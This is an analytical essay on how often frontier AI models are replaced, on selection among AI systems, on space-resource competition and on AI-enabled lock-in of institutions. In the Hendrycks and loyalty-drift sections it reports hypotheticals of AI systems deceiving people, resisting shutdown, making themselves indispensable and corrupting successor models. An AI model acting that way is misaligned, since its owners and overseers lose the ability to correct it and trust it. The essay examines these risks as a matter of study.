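Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, launched a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge and office work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it on 28 October with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

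Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). By 11 November it held first place with 65 points (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*), so Carbon had led for two weeks at most. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third the next day with 61 points. It was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

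The other two companies replaced their largest models about every ten weeks. Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which topped an older version of the index on 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came 75 days after the first tests of GPT-6 Astra, which are dated 3 September in the changelog of Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. At that rate, a company would replace its leading model about 260 times in 50 years, the average time between changes of owner in the earlier examples.

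The leading companies hardly changed. In January, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the three best models, only two points apart, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Google and OpenAI were already tied for the lead in June 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results* (2025).

Google's results in 2026 show how an owner can outlast its models. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index early in the year, four points ahead of Anthropic's best model, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By 30 September the same model scored 30, while GPT-6 Astra and Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The old model was far behind, but Google still had its chips, staff and money, and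 four weeks later the company was back in first place.

Ten months is too short to tell how durable these positions are. Even if each of the three companies lost its position once every five years on average, all three would keep their positions for ten months about 60% of the time.

First place on an index is also only a rough measure of which model is winning. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied in September, but on October's new set of tests they scored 50 and 57. Changing the tests produced that seven-point gap, which is larger than the lead of any model that took first place afterwards. Customers also care about price and speed. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, while Neon averaged about 21 minutes and $6.44. Several models can therefore stay in use at once, each for the jobs that suit it.

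### Generation time and doubling time

Release dates can make generations look shorter than they are. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). But Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a leading model takes about three months. OpenAI must have been working on both models at once, so the first can't have contributed much to the second.

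Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published on 28 August, treats generation time as the neglected quantity in forecasts of AI that improves AI. Here the feedback loop is one system helping to build a better one. Doubling time mixes the length of a loop with the size of the improvement:

D = T / log₂(A₂/A₁),

where D is the doubling time, T is the generation time, and A₁ and A₂ are the system's ability before and after the loop. A loop that takes one second and doubles ability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

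Two developers can improve their models at the same yearly rate but go through very different numbers of rounds of selection. Suppose one doubles its model's ability with a single new model each year, while the other builds a new model every month and improves it by 6% each time, which also doubles its ability in a year. The second developer has 12 chances a year to drop a bad variant and build on a good one, while the first has only one.

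A minimum generation time also limits how explosive growth can be. If each loop took half as long as the one before, ability could in theory become infinite by a particular date, like output in Davidson's equation. But if no loop can be shorter than some minimum, the number of loops in any period is at most the length of the period divided by that minimum. This holds even if ability grows a thousandfold in one loop and a millionfold in the next, so that the doubling time shrinks towards zero.

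In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a scenario with no minimum time for each doubling of computer speed. AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. At that rate, they would complete infinitely many doublings in four years. If each doubling took at least a week, they would complete eight in the same four years and about 52 in each year after that.

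Real loops have very different lengths. By the paper's estimates, redesigning the software around a model can take seconds and improving its main training takes months, while replacing the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if the slower ones make no progress. For example, an AI system that keeps rewriting its own instructions may find a few good changes, but the underlying model doesn't change.

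The table below compares three generation times over three years, assuming that each generation improves ability by 10%. The last column tracks a trait that 1% of models in use have at the start, such as a manner that makes customers reluctant to switch. Each generation raises a model's odds of having the trait by 20%.

| Generation time | Generations in three years | Improvement in ability | Models with the favoured trait |
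|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 6 | 1.8-fold | 3% |
| One month | 36 | 31-fold | 88% |
| One week | 156 | 2.9 million-fold | over 99.9% |

If generations stay at today's three months, there would be 12 of them, and a rare trait would reach about 8%. Selection would have little effect with six-month generations, but monthly generations would make the trait normal. In every row, the expected number of owner replacements is 0.06, assuming an owner's position changes hands once every 50 years on average.

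Weekly generations would probably not each bring a full 10% improvement, because a week leaves little time for training and testing. The example also leaves out luck, which would matter if a few companies each chose among a few candidates. But the gap between models and owners could widen even without weekly generations. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a tenfold speed-up of research, which would fit a decade of progress into each year. It would also fit ten times as many model generations into the career of a chief executive or head of state.

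### How far AI itself could improve

Physical limits also cap the number of doublings in AI progress. Davidson and colleagues estimate this cap in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. They give the room for growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, each equal to 3.32 doublings.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Doublings | Running total of doublings |
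|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 40 | 40 |
| Better chips | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| More chips, using energy on Earth | 5 | 17 | 76 |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | 9 | 30 | 106 |

The software figure is the sum of two estimates. They suppose that training the first AI as able as the best humans takes 10²⁹ calculations, while a human brain needs about 10²⁴ to learn what it knows. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore cut the calculations needed by five orders of magnitude. They guess, with very wide uncertainty, that software could improve on the brain by a further seven orders of magnitude. These add up to 12, but their summary gives 13, which would add about three doublings.

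The minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information limits how efficient chips can become. Engineers could get two of the six remaining orders of magnitude in efficiency with present kinds of chip, but would need new technology for the rest. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond this limit. Total energy use on Earth can double about 13 more times. The number of chips can double more times than that, presumably because chips use only a small part of the world's energy today.

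Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. At that rate, 40 software doublings would take 25 years. They also think it conceivable that effective compute could one day double daily, about 100 times as fast as now, and 40 doublings would then take 40 days. They estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop will speed up by itself once AI does the research, and about 90% if AI also designs and builds the chips.

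The formula for shares implies that over forty doublings, an owner could go from 10% of all effective compute to 90% by growing 17% faster than its rivals, instead of the 64% needed over the 13 doublings available to industry. But the extra doublings add fewer rounds of selection among owners than this comparison suggests. Software is much easier to copy than a power station, and an owner that doubles the efficiency of its software does not double its factories or land. Ability also rises slowly with effective compute. In recent years, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models, has taken a thousandfold increase, so forty doublings, or twelve orders of magnitude, would give only about four such jumps.

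The ceiling also does not fix the number of model generations. Developers who improved effective compute tenfold with each model would use up all 12 orders of magnitude of software progress in 12 generations. If they improved it by 10% each time, they would need 290 generations. They could also keep replacing models after reaching the ceiling, for instance to change a model's manner or comply with a new law.

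The kind of progress matters more to owners than the number of models. A rapid improvement in software alone would favour whoever already had the most AI chips and the best algorithms, which Davidson and colleagues expect to be one or more US companies. If progress also required better chips, the firms that make them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence. If it required many more chip factories, influence would spread to owners of mines, building firms and power plants in many countries. In each case, owners of something scarce would gain an advantage they could keep even if AI models were replaced every month.

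### Workers who own themselves

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a future in which replacing workers would also change whose aims prevail. Emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, run the economy. An emulation thinks and feels as the scanned person did, and anyone with a spare computer can run another copy.

Hanson places this economy in a sequence of growth eras. Within each era the economy doubles at a steady pace, and then a short transition leads to much faster growth. The doubling times are about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 for farmers and 15 for industry. *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on Hanson's blog, puts the forager era at about two million years and supposes that an emulation economy might double every month. In the Fox Business interview *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests*, Hanson dates the start of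 farming to about 10,000 years ago. In his book on emulations, he suggests that their era might last only a year or two. Dividing an era's length by its doubling time gives the number of doublings in that era.

| Era | Approximate length | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years | 250,000 years | 8 |
| Farming | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 10 |
| Industry so far | 200 years | 15 years | at most 13 |
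| Emulations | 1 to 2 years | 1 month | 12 to 24 |

The industrial figure is an upper limit because the first industrial economies grew more slowly than today's. The older figures are less reliable. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who has modelled long-run growth warns that the data are too poor for elaborate mathematics to add much to informal argument. A smoothly accelerating curve might fit the data about as well as a series of eras of steady growth.

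If the counts are roughly right, every era has allowed about as many doublings as industry has left on Earth. Hanson still expects selection among emulations to be extremely strong, because an employer can fill every post with copies of the best worker available. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 different emulations on 1,000 computers, and one is 20% more productive than the rest. The firm can delete the other 999 and run copies of the best. That emulation's share of the workforce rises from 0.1% to 100% in the time it takes to copy the files, and the economy need not double for this to happen. If its descendants could spread only by growing 20% faster than the others', they would reach half the workforce only after their rivals had doubled about 50 times.

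Hanson therefore expects copies of fewer than a thousand people to do most of the work. Anyone can make more copies whenever wages exceed the cost of running one, so wages fall until they barely cover the computer, its electricity and its cooling. Emulations who insist on long holidays, or who refuse to let anyone copy them, lose their places to others who don't. A typical emulation in Hanson's scenario runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it would experience the month in which the economy doubles as 83 years, which is enough time for training and a whole career.

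Employers in this economy want skill and diligence, but a billion copies of a scanned person also bring that person's loves, loyalties and beliefs. An AI system that faithfully serves its owner doesn't bring aims of its own. A billion copies of it all work for the owner's aims, whatever happened to the models they replaced.

Even among emulations, dominating the workforce might bring little control over resources. Workers whose wages barely cover their running costs save almost nothing, so most of the income goes to whoever owns the computers and the land. Hanson expects ordinary humans to own much of both at first and to grow rich as a result. They might not keep this wealth, since the emulations would run the companies, the police and the army.

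### Hendrycks's argument from 2023

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, made the best-known case that selection will shape the goals of AI systems. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution, none of which refers to genes or cells. The members of a population must differ from each other, they must pass on some of their traits, and some traits must lead to more descendants than others.

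Hendrycks thought AI systems would probably meet all three conditions. Many developers would build many different systems. New systems would inherit code, data and methods from old ones, and companies would keep the systems that worked best for them and drop the rest. Selection could also be faster than in nature, because AI systems don't have to grow up and breed as animals do.

The paper then argues that a company that had people check every decision would be slower than a rival that let its AI act alone. Competition would therefore push companies and armies to hand over more and more decisions, even if their leaders disliked doing so. Among AI systems with that much freedom, those that protected their own survival and influence would tend to last longer, and some would do so by deceiving people or making themselves hard to switch off. Selfish AI could therefore become common without anyone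 designing it. Hendrycks recommends giving AI systems better goals and internal safeguards, and making agreements to soften the competition.

The releases of autumn 2026 fit the first half of this argument well, because the models differed, their developers built on earlier work, and a better model could take first place within days. The releases are not evidence for the second half. They were ranked by an index of ability, which does not measure whether a model is selfish, and a model can climb that ranking just by becoming a better tool, for example by answering more physics questions.

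### When aims pass intact, and when they don't

Whether the second half follows depends on what each new model inherits. The influence of an owner's aims can be written as a product:

influence = s × f,

where s is the owner's share of all AI work and f is the fraction of that work that really serves the owner. If every new model takes over its owner's aims exactly, f is always 1. Selection can still make the models faster, cheaper or more persuasive, but it can't make them less loyal, because there are no disloyal variants for it to favour. The influence of the owner's aims then equals its share, whether it has replaced its models six times or 156.

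Better models can still raise s. An owner whose models let its industry grow 10% faster than its rivals' would go from 10% of the total to 21% in 13 doublings, but only if it kept that lead throughout. If three companies take turns having the best model, each company's gains while ahead roughly cancel its losses while behind. In that case, fast selection among models has little effect on owners' shares, which depend more on who started with the most chips, who reinvests most, who is lucky and who can keep a discovery secret.

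The competitive pressure to delegate that Hendrycks describes also has a different effect when AI is faithful. An owner that stops checking every decision gains speed and loses nothing, because the AI decides as the owner would have wanted. The pressure leads to a loss of control only if some of the AI systems given power have other aims.

Small losses of loyalty add up quickly when generations are short. Suppose each new generation loses 1% of the remaining loyalty, so that f falls to 0.99ⁿ after n generations. Over the three years in the earlier table, f would fall to 94% with six-month generations, 70% with monthly ones and 21% with weekly ones. An owner with a steady third of all AI work would then have 31%, 23% or 7% of the total serving its aims. To keep f at 99% through 156 generations, each generation could lose only about one part in 15,500 of the remaining loyalty.

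This calculation assumes the losses are accidental. If disloyal variants were also better at staying in use, f would fall faster, and Hendrycks's argument would apply in full. A model that spent some effort making itself indispensable might look to its owner like an especially useful one.

Losses need not build up this way if owners compare each new model with a fixed record of what they want. If a 1% error started afresh in every generation, f would stay at 99% however many times the models were replaced. But owners would need a method of checking that a disloyal model could not tamper with. One danger listed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is that, when AI builds AI, a single system with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. With weekly generations, an owner that audited its models once a year might not find out until 52 generations later.

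## Dividing the Sun's energy

Sunlight and waste heat limit energy use on Earth to about 13 more doublings, but machines orbiting the Sun avoid both limits. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than a billionth of that reaches Earth. Once energy use equals all the sunlight Earth receives, it could double about 31 more times, for a total of 44 doublings from today's level.

In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classed a civilization that uses its star's whole output as Type II, one step above a civilization that uses its planet's sunlight. He expected humanity to reach Type II in about 3,200 years at 1% growth a year. At 3%, it would take about 1,000 years. At Binder's rate with construction lags, a doubling every 1.2 years, it would take about 53. Even in that fastest case, an owner's position would change hands about once along the way, if positions change hands every 50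 years on average.

*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) disputes that growth can continue that far. A straight line fits the past six decades of energy use very well, and if that linear growth continued, reaching the Sun's output would take about 100,000 times the age of the universe. The paper concludes that Type II is probably out of reach, but concedes that the data cannot distinguish the straight line from an exponential curve. The data also come from an economy that could not build its own workers. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) instead extends the growth since 1975 and projects that humanity will use as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun by about 2500. It calls later projections more speculative.

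### Taking Mercury apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that catch its light. He soon clarified that a solid shell, which many people had pictured, is mechanically impossible (Smith 2021, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*). A Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors in orbit, could work. Its owners could build it a piece at a time, and each collector would supply energy as soon as it was in place.

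*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) contains the best-known construction plan, designed to test whether humanity could power launches to other galaxies. The plan is to take Mercury apart and turn it into collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. A full sphere at that distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over that area, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

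Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy to throw rock and metal into space. Other machines turn this material into collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury so that more material can go up. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that

- a third of the sunlight that falls on a collector reaches Mercury as useful energy,
- a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, at nine megajoules per kilogram,
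- half of the material is suitable for collectors,
- five years pass before the material is a working collector in the right orbit.

On these figures, a square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, of which 3 gigawatts are useful and 0.3 gigawatts are used to lift material. That lifts 33 kilograms a second, enough for about 4 square metres of collectors, or 135 square kilometres in a year. A collector therefore lifts enough material to replace itself in under three days, but the replacement takes another five years to start working.

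In the simulation, power rises in five-year steps at first and then more smoothly. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The last collectors would presumably start operating five years later.

Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes 55 doublings, one about every seven months, but only about six generations of collectors. Each generation is hundreds of times larger than the one before. The wait between generations is therefore much longer than the doubling time, although *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on space governance, equates the two in a reply to a reader. Still, cutting the wait from five years to one would reduce the doubling time from about eight months to ten weeks, by the formula used earlier for construction lags in industry on Earth.

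The swarm takes 55 doublings, compared with 44 for total energy use, because it starts small and needs 11 doublings to collect as much energy as the world uses today. As with the first robots, an owner that missed those early rounds could still buy into the swarm later.

Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, gets a similar count from a different plan. A factory on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid makes more machinery from local materials, and after about 50 doublings it supplies 3 × 10²⁴ watts of electricity. That is 0.8% of the Sun's output, which leaves room for about seven more doublings.

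Smith's far more modest plan calls for 5.5 billion satellites around Mars, which is cooler than Mercury and easier for spacecraft to reach. Within 50 years of the start of construction, their output would match the world's 2019 energy use. This would roughly double the energy used today, so the competition described here would have barely begun.

### Heat and collisions

The most serious problem with Armstrong and Sandberg's plan is heat. Towards the end, a large part of the Sun's output would go to Mercury, whose surface is only a seventh as large as Earth's. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman calculates that if all the Sun's power ended up there as heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 K, and Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K.

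Launches therefore have to slow down about two decades into the project, when the surface becomes as hot as the machinery can withstand. If each joule of lifting work produces only one joule of waste heat, which is a more optimistic assumption than Armstrong and Sandberg's, taking the whole planet apart would take about 50 years at a surface temperature of 4,000 K, 850 years at 2,000 K and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 K.

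The heat limit would also change what determines each owner's share. Once it took effect, with roughly 16 to 20 doublings left, Mercury could release only a fixed amount of material each year. An owner's growth would then depend on how much of Mercury's surface it held, and reinvesting more than its rivals would no longer help.

Thinner collectors would largely avoid the problem. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over stiffer struts. The film alone would need a five-hundredth of the material their calculation assumes. At 2,000 K, Mercury could supply it in about three years instead of 850. The asteroid belt could also supply enough, since the film would weigh about a seventh as much as all its asteroids. Asteroids also have weak gravity, and because they are far apart, heat would not build up in one place. Struts, engines and computers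 would add to the total, but probably not enough to cause a delay of centuries.

Collectors that surround the Sun have to cross each other's paths unless somebody steers them, so a finished swarm is at risk of collisions. *Ground to Dust* (2025) describes how one crash can produce hundreds of fast fragments, each able to destroy another collector, until the whole swarm is dust. According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), a full swarm left on random orbits would start destroying itself immediately. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which light reflectors use the pressure of sunlight to stay in orbits stacked in parallel, which reduces the number of crossings.

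The owners of a shared swarm would therefore depend on each other much more than the owners of factories on Earth do. If one owner lost a war or stopped steering its collectors, the debris could ruin everyone. Such a disaster would be a form of drift, because it would hit fast and slow growers alike. The risk also gives the owners a reason to agree early on who may build where.

It is unclear how fast any of this could happen. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects that many people predict Dyson swarms within a few years of automated AI research, while almost nobody works out how hard they would be to build. It identifies only one public attempt to combine such engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, which is Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could double within weeks. If a swarm doubled every four weeks, 31 doublings would take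 less than two and a half years. However, Binder's design is for Earth, where nothing has to be launched.

### Keeping what you build, or dividing it first

If owners expand gradually and each keeps what it builds, all 31 doublings beyond Earth are rounds of selection. An owner with 10% of industry when the expansion into space begins could reach 90% by the end of them by growing 23% faster than its rivals. If it instead had 10% at the start of the 13 doublings on Earth, growing 16% faster throughout all 44 doublings would be enough.

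Owners could instead divide the sunlight before they build. Each owner's industry would still double repeatedly, but only within its own portion, so its final share would be the share it received at the start. The next table compares the outcomes for three owners that have 60%, 30% and 10% of industry when they leave Earth. The smallest grows 23% faster than the other two.

| How owners reach the ceiling | Largest owner | Middle owner | Smallest, fastest-growing owner |
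|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what it builds | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Division in proportion to industry | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Equal division | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Largest owner takes everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The date of the division matters too. If the owners built freely for ten doublings and then divided the rest in proportion to what they had, the smallest owner would end up with 34%.

A division of sunlight only works if it holds while some portions are still unused. Two owners might start out equal, each with a right to half of the sunlight, but one doubles its energy use every year and grows 23% faster than the other. The faster owner would be using all of its half after 31 years. By then its neighbour would have completed only 25 doublings, have less than a fiftieth as much energy, and need seven more years to catch up. The agreement would have to be very robust to survive those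 seven years, because a great deal of sunlight would be going to waste next to a more powerful owner with no room left to grow.

Collectors closer to the Sun can block light from reaching those further out, so dividing orbits among owners would not be enough. At half the distance, a collector needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same amount of light. Owners would need rights to an amount of sunlight, with limits on what anyone could build closer to the Sun.

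### Grabbing new resources

In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson considers the division of the solar system. A lead in technology disappears once the leader reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. But if a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the Sun's energy while it was ahead, the others would still have only 10% of the energy even after matching its technology.

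If countries claim sunlight in proportion to their output, space does not increase anyone's share. A country with 60% of output gets 60% of the sunlight. But these claims would make a temporary lead permanent, even if the leading country just happened to be ahead when cheap launches began.

A country with 60% of output would increase its share if it could seize almost all of the Sun's energy. Davidson regards such a seizure as plausible but does not try to settle whether it is possible. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist, since whoever controlled the Sun's energy could dominate them completely. The leader might reduce their resistance by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth. If the seizure succeeded, the leader would gain in one step what it could otherwise get only by growing about 24% faster than everyone else for 31 doublings.

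### Whether the first builder would win

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever starts a swarm first could end up controlling the Sun. In its reconstruction of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a swarm grows about 80-fold in the first four years after the feedback loop takes hold, and 150-fold in five. If the first builder had invested $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

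That comparison overstates how decisive the lead is. A government that believed its future was at stake could find $40 billion, which is about 0.04% of a year's world output, though it might not be able to make and launch the equipment quickly enough, as the essay points out. But on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the swarm would take about a decade to collect as much energy as everyone on Earth used. Until then, it would be a small part of the world's resources, and a rival with a large economy on Earth could catch up. After that, the late starter would have no economy larger than the first swarm to draw on, and a four-year delay would leave it with about 1% of the two swarms' combined energy if nobody divided the sunlight.

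The first builder might try to avoid attention. It could pass its work off as asteroid mining, turn its thin collectors edge-on to Earth or build on the far side of the Sun. The essay gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long. One commenter doubts even that, because most of the necessary technology does not exist yet and developing it quickly would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, too large to keep secret.

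Another commenter agrees that a one-year gap would be decisive, but for that reason expects no such gap among owners who have the technology. The commenter argues that anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that they would all be racing already. This is convincing for rivals of similar ability, but less so for an owner whose rockets are several years behind.

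Such a gap exists today. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) finds that Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing, is the only vehicle on course to make large-scale building in orbit affordable soon. Its closest competitors appear to be three to five years behind. SpaceX also owns a leading AI developer, and early in 2026 it asked US regulators to let it operate up to a million data-centre satellites. In Forethought's slow scenario, orbital data centres use about 4 gigawatts by the end of 2031, slightly more than the useful power of Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of panels. These satellites could not copy themselves, so the 55 doublings would not have begun. If SpaceX still had a three-to-five-year lead when the doublings began, that lead would amount to between five and nine doublings.

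A leader could also try to stop rivals from reaching space by filling the space around Earth with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to work. A rocket passes through the crowded orbits in about eight minutes, and at present about one launch in two million would end in a fatal collision. Even if accidental collisions made those orbits 500,000 times as dangerous, more than three-quarters of launches would get through, and each successful launch would cost about 28% more. Deliberately releasing fine debris could be more effective, especially for a leader that already had a self-sufficient base elsewhere in space. By Forethought's formula, about 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized particles would cause an average of one collision per rocket. But that much would be hard to launch quickly or in secret, and rivals could add shielding.

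Owners can block each other's light, which also counts against the first builder. According to the essay, this would probably set off a race towards the Sun, with each owner building inside the others until its collectors overheat. The owner with the most heat-resistant design would win, and might well have started late.

Competition on Earth may decide the outcome before any contest for the Sun's energy begins. One commenter suspects that accelerating growth on Earth alone would give a leader a decisive advantage. As described earlier, a bloc that starts with 60% of world output could have well over 90% by the time it runs out of room on Earth. The essay's author roughly agrees that the contest on Earth matters more, giving it about 70% of the influence over the long-term future and the contest for the Sun 30%. Both views are personal guesses, but under either one, a contest in the solar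 system might begin with shares that are already very unequal.

### What space law says about ownership

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law on the subject. It has 114 parties, including every major spacefaring nation, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Equity in the Space Frontier*. Article II bans national appropriation of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A government therefore cannot lawfully claim half of Mercury or a band of orbits.

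The law is less clear on whether it may take material away. The Moon Agreement would have created an international system for managing space resources and sharing them among all countries. But only 17 countries are party to it, none of them a major space power, and Common Wealth's *Star Wars* reports that Saudi Arabia has left. The Space Review explains that lawyers therefore have to work out the rules for mining from the general principles of the 1967 treaty.

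Some governments have already adopted the interpretation that a company may own the metal it removes from an asteroid, although nobody may own the asteroid itself. A 2015 US law gives American citizens rights to the resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws, according to Space4Peace's *The race to mine the moon is on*. The Artemis Accords, which are non-binding arrangements between the United States and other countries, add "safety zones" around operations.

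*3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that building a swarm is currently legal. Space probes already collect sunlight in orbit around the Sun, and Japan and the United States have kept the asteroid samples their missions brought back, with little objection. These precedents are tiny, however, and removing a few tonnes of rock leaves the rest of the asteroid for others. A company that turned all of Mercury into collectors would leave nothing for anyone else, and it is hard to see how that could avoid being appropriation by use.

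These rules favour gradual expansion over division in advance. They forbid governments to claim sunlight they cannot yet use, and they let whoever arrives first keep what it extracts. That would allow all 31 doublings to act as rounds of selection, but it would also reward a head start, and the treaty has no enforcement body to stop a leader from taking everything.

Countries could still negotiate a division by treaty. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that governments may agree most easily on questions that are not yet urgent. A country that does not know whether it will lead has some reason to accept equal or proportional shares, as insurance against ending up with nothing. Once one owner's swarm is doubling every seven months, that owner will know it is ahead and have much less reason to sign.

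## Institutions built to last indefinitely

Any owner that signed a treaty to divide the Sun's energy would want a guarantee that it would still hold decades later, when another signatory might be far stronger. AI may make such guarantees possible, and it may also let a uler or a government stay in power indefinitely. Either could cause lock-in, and so end the rounds of selection, long before anyone reaches a resource limit.

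*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution could preserve a detailed set of values, keep acting on them and prevent anyone from stopping it, assuming AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Under the paper's definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in when the range of likely long-run outcomes shrinks sharply. A ruler who could still give up power but almost certainly won't would therefore count.

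### Storing, enforcing and defending values

Storing the values is the easiest part. Nobody can ask the people who wrote an old constitution about a technology they never imagined. But an AI system could study the views of an institution's founders on many difficult cases, and later answer new questions as they would have.

Computers can also keep such a system intact. Suppose that each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of damage between inspections, independently of the others. A computer that keeps three copies and uses the majority value gets the digit wrong about once in 3,400 inspections. With five copies, the rate is about once in 100,000. Errors become exponentially rarer as copies are added, so values could survive for billions of years without a mistake. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would have to spread them around the world.

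Keeping AI systems loyal to those values is harder. They would run the army, the police and everything else the institution needed, and would have to keep learning about the world. If their goals are mixed up with the rest of their knowledge, as human goals seem to be, learning could change those goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its systems to a tested state and have fresh copies supervise experienced ones. For important decisions, it could start several copies of the original system, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer. If some argument kept turning systems disloyal, the institution could prevent them from encountering it. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or halt all technological progress.

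Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying civilization, or an average wait of a million years. An AI civilization would be hardier, since it could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the Sun.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It could then guard against human enemies by assigning one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, seven times world output. If computing became 100 times cheaper and the economy doubled four times, the cost would be 0.4% of output. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

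They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could prevent any change. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years, unless it met an alien civilization. Their main doubt is whether AI systems can be kept loyal.

Finnveden and colleagues don't argue that anyone will build such an institution, or that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived. Perhaps almost nobody would want to commit to a goal they could never revise. They also accept that lock-in might not take great effort, because values might settle by default if people stopped ageing, inventions ran out, and AI could serve any aim reliably and equally well. Under the last condition, people with different values could copy each other's strategies perfectly, so no set of values would have a growth advantage.

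### Which replacements would stop

Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why governments have fallen or changed course in the past. Each can cause replacement events.

| Source of change | Past example | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war and ended after 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the direction of communist states | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI rulers |
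| New technologies that favour new values | Farming favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread | An end to major inventions, or a coalition too dominant to overtake |
| Internal rebellion | Coups and revolutions | Loyal AI in place of soldiers and officials, and overwhelming force against everyone else |

An owner with good enough technology could deal with ageing and rebellion by itself. Whether it could deal with the other two depends on its rivals, unless it is already dominant.

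Experts disagree about how much difference an end to ageing would make. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If rulers lasted 20 years on average, four more years would reduce the yearly chance of replacement from 5% to 4.2%. Five dictatorships would then replace their rulers about 2.1 times in total per decade, instead of 2.5.

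Loyal AI would probably matter more. Many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces join in or stand aside, and machines that faithfully served the ruler would do neither.

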